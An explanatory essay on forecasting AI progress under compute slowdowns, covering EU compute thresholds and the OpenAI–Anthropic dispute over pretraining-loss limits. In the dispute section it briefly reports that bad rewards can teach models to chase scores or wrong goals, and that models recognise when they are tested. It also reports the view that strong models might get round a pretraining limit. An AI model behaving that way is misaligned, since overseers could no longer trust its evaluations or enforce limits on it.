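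Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is experiment compute. F is any smooth function that turns effective training compute, A × C, into a time horizon. The second equation is the one Epoch AI took from Charles Jones, with experiment compute as the only input to research. Because ideas get harder to find, algorithmic efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if experiment compute keeps growing. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute.

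Whitfill and colleagues also assume that a developer divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, g, and:

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Since the time horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute had each grown at a roughly constant rate, they infer that ε was constant. If ε stays constant, time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth.

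If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic rate halves, because ln 2 is half of ln 4. The time horizon then also grows half as fast, so a doubling time of 7 months becomes 14 months.

The delay this causes depends on when the slowdown starts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the time horizon passed two hours in August 2025. A month's work is about 170 hours, which is 6.4 doublings away. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would reach that level in spring 2029. If the doubling time rises to 14 months at the start of 2028, the last 2.3 doublings would take 32 months instead of 16, which moves the date to the second half of 2030. AI would reach tasks that take a person a year almost three and a half years later than it would without the slowdown, because more of the doublings come after the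 slowdown starts.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They assumed that compute growth would stay at its 2029–30 rate after that and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Under these assumptions, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. This is later than in the halving example because the projected slowdown is sharper. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, since AI reaches that standard later and more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth slows. They call the scenario mainly illustrative.

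### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant and training methods stay the same, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

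A single slope fitted both families fairly well, with an R² of 0.91 after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The line flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with less text per parameter. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.95. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families, which is a small sample.

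Some of the flattening may be real. When Whitfill and colleagues let the returns to compute fall with scale, they projected that a compute slowdown would delay AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two, because each further gain in ability would take more compute.

The estimated slope was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year. Together with fourfold annual growth in training compute, that gives a doubling time of 6.9 months, and each contributes about half. If compute growth halved but algorithmic efficiency kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the doubling time would rise only to 9.4 months. In the model it rises to 14 months, because the second equation makes algorithmic progress slow along with compute. The 3.5-fold estimate is uncertain,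 with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

### AI that speeds up its own research

The second equation has no term for labour, so in the model, running more AI researchers does not make a company's methods improve faster unless its experiment compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software intelligence explosion, and that their model would stop applying once one began. As a check, they added human labour but not AI labour, and assumed that the number of human staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, for a doubling time of just under 13 months.

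Events in 2026 cast doubt on this assumption. METR's study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. In the model, only faster growth in experiment compute could have caused that. If training and experiment compute had both been growing fourfold a year and contributed equally, experiment compute would have had to grow 64-fold a year (4³) to double the pace. Even a speed-up of 1.3 times, the low end of what METR thought plausible, would have required about ninefold growth a year. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose only about fivefold in the year to mid-2026. Something else must have contributed, and METR's best guess is that it was mostly AI labour.

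Davidson (2026) draws a narrower conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the acceleration is evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster, which is close to what Whitfill and colleagues assume. But the acceleration does not test the moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. It also does not show how well new methods would work if training runs stopped growing.

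The assumption of a constant growth rate has also held up poorly. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, a time horizon of two hours in August 2025 would reach one month around the end of 2027, so a compute slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to delay it.

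Time horizons measured on benchmarks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which the time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) notes that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any would be long enough.

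### Time for research and regulation

Safety researchers would have very different amounts of time depending on which of these views is right. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a probability of under 4% to an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's findings. In response, the blogger thezvi put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

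If planners expect that system in 2027, they will work on safeguards for models much like today's, such as better monitoring and protection against theft. If they plan for 2033, they also have time to train new researchers and develop methods that need years of testing. However, a delay caused by a bottleneck adds less useful time than its length, because safety research uses the same chips and often the same staff as the rest of AI development. When compute is short, work with distant benefits could lose out, as long-term research reportedly did at Google.

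Legislators have to allow for the time it takes to make a law and bring it into force. The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023, but its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026. Over three years, the time horizon grows about sixfold with a 14-month doubling time, 35-fold with a 7-month one, and more than 500-fold with a 4-month one. A legislature that expects a slowdown can wait to see how AI develops before it drafts a law, but if no slowdown comes, AI will be much more capable when the law takes effect than when it was drafted.

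### Legal compute thresholds

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (ai-act-law.eu). Developers of such models have extra duties because the law treats the models as a systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that took effect in July left the duties on general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

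The threshold is now easy to reach, since 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s costs about $19 million at October 2026 rents. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts expected tens of models to pass it within months. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, but as of April the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, and a way for developers to rebut the presumption.

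Whether legislators should lower or raise the threshold depends on its purpose. If they want it to mark a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as methods improve. With algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, a model trained three years later needs a 27th of the compute, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. If they want it to mark the frontier, it has to rise with the largest training runs. Fourfold annual growth would take it from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three years. But according to Kaplan, a threshold that high would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

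If training compute stopped growing, a compute threshold meant to track the frontier could stay where it was, but one meant to mark a fixed level of ability would still have to fall for as long as methods kept improving, because models would need less compute to reach that level.

Regular updates would not solve every problem, because training itself has changed. When the EU drafted the Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning can add much more ability per FLOP than pretraining. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which was probably the model it started from. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though o1 also used more compute to answer each question. Adding up training FLOP would show almost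 no difference between the two models.

Regulators also leave some compute out of their counts. When developers distil a large model into a small one, regulators usually count only the small model's training. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of a larger language model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a distilled copy of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but a US executive order that has since been revoked did not. Neither counted the compute for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers can also make a model more capable without further training by connecting it to tools such as web search.

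Epoch AI still considers compute thresholds useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and the figure means the same thing at every company. Regulators could use thresholds to decide which models to examine, and then rely on tests of what those models can do. They could also regulate whole companies or particular uses of AI, which would make it less important to count each model's compute correctly.

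### When a shortage ends suddenly

A shortage that delays AI progress is safest if it eases slowly. If developers keep improving their methods while they wait for chips, they build up an overhang, which is progress they can't yet use at full scale. When the chips arrive, AI systems' abilities can jump.

The slope from the Llama and Qwen test gives a rough idea of how far the time horizon could jump when compute catches up. If training compute stays flat for two years when it would otherwise have quadrupled each year, catching up means a 16-fold increase. That makes the time horizon about 3.5 times as long, which is a year's progress at the old pace in a single step. The jump could be bigger if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the best methods gain most from scale. A planner who had treated the two years of flat compute as a new trend would have set the wrong dates for later developments.

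The world's supply of chips cannot suddenly grow 16-fold, because factories and data centres open in stages, but one company's training run can grow much faster than that supply. Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a developer could make its next run several times larger by postponing experiments and using their compute.

Something like this may have happened in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explained that OpenAI had started the year with about 500,000 AI chips. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the next step in its progression, would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 with less compute and improved it with methods that needed less compute than pretraining. Several analysts quoted in the article expected the growth of pretraining to pause, not end.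 OpenAI attributed the sharp fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to AI automation. More compute probably accounts for some of the fall, but the company has not said how much came from better methods.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that deliberate limits also build up an overhang. If developers agree not to train stronger models but keep looking for better methods, a developer that breaks the agreement could quickly return to near the original trend. Competitors could also get the unused methods through spying or leaks. Larsen and colleagues still think such a pause can be worthwhile, since an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the time gained. Developers might also lift the limit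 gradually, or never.

### The dispute over pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning that models write before they answer.

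Pretraining loss has an advantage over compute as a basis for limits because it also falls when methods improve. A developer that halves the compute a model needs could train a stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but it would still be constrained by a limit on loss. Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as loss fell. On OpenAI's main test set, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation, and 0.91 for GPT-4, which could reason step by step. A model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities at 0.68–0.70, but can't say which.

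Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that reinforcement learning raises ability without changing pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
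|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

Kaplan also expects a limit to change what developers do. They might train smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can then teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed less misaligned behaviour than its smaller ones, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Lorica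 (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the wait to find better training methods.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Pachocki had said that one of the weaknesses of his measure was that it neglected advances outside pretraining, and had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan agrees that shared measures are needed. He would combine a capability index with direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, a measure of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside the companies. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model to build its successor.

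A limit on pretraining is a bottleneck that developers impose on themselves. It works only if reinforcement learning can't make up for the missing pretraining, which is still disputed. The table shows that reinforcement learning made up for a great deal in 2024 and 2025, when developers had barely begun to scale it. Nobody knows how far a model with a fixed pretraining loss can still improve. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training, and that these models could then get round the limit.

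Loss is also hard to compare and easy to manipulate. Companies test on different texts and split them into tokens differently. According to thezvi, Microsoft showed that comparison is possible by reporting a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model on OpenAI's test set, using the same tokens. But a company could make a strong model look weak. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its measured loss would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. On balance, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into better pretraining methods.

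A self-imposed limit also differs from a chip shortage because it slows only the companies that accept it, whereas a shortage affects everyone who buys chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13–14 months behind if they could not learn from them. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have fewer advances to copy, so the United States would probably lose only part of its lead.

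### Two ways to be wrong

If planners expect a slowdown that never comes, powerful systems arrive before the safeguards are ready. Companies may by then be using those systems to build the next ones, so AI would progress more in each month of delay than in the month before. Some of the damage, such as the theft of a model's parameters, would be impossible to undo.

Failing to identify a slowdown in AI development wastes effort. Researchers rush out partial fixes when they had time to develop better ones, and companies pay for protections years before they need them. Legislators may also adopt a poor metric too early, as the EU arguably did with training compute. People can correct most of these mistakes later.

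A simple calculation shows how the comparison affects a decision. Let p be the probability of a slowdown, H the harm from being unprepared if none comes, and W the waste from preparing early if one does. Preparing early is better on average when:

(1 − p) × H > p × W

If the harm H is ten times the waste W, early preparation is the better choice unless the chance of a slowdown is above about 91% (10/11). If H is only twice W, the limit is about 67%. Since nobody can measure H or W, the formula mainly shows that two planners with the same forecast can reasonably choose different plans. A planner who considers the harm much worse than the waste needs very strong evidence of a coming bottleneck before relying on one, and the evidence in late 2026 is far weaker than that.

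### Plans that work at either pace

Planners can prepare for more than one date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 might allow or if it fails when the crucial events come later. That favours work that takes a long time to arrange and is useful however fast AI develops, such as protecting models from theft or training auditors. Emergency measures that a company can sustain for only a few months are better kept in reserve.

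Other safeguards can start when AI reaches a certain level, whatever the year. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time to put the safeguard in place. If that takes 12 months, the trigger depends on the doubling time of the measure used:

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 55% |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 30% |
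| 4 months | 8-fold | 12.5% |

A planner unsure of the pace could set the trigger at 12.5%, so that the safeguard would be ready even on the fastest of these paths. This plan also works if AI progresses at the slowest pace, but the trigger would then come 42 months before the danger, and the safeguard would be in place two and a half years early. A safeguard that takes only three months to prepare would need a trigger at about 59% on the fastest path, so shortening the preparation would let a cautious planner act later.

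Triggers work only if someone notices in time that AI has reached them. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it had not reached that point. After reading METR's report in November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company seemed to have reached it, according to thezvi. With a doubling time of four months, a three-month delay in recognising a trigger uses up a quarter of a 12-month preparation period.

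Regular reporting would shorten such delays. Anthropic wants developers to publish their use of compute, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee its actions. Planners could also use these figures to spot a real bottleneck. If AI's share of the research kept rising while capability scores improved more slowly, for example, a shortage of compute or data would be a likely cause, and planners could postpone the safeguards whose triggers were furthest off. They would need to watch for the end of the shortage, since new chips could bring the next trigger forward within months.
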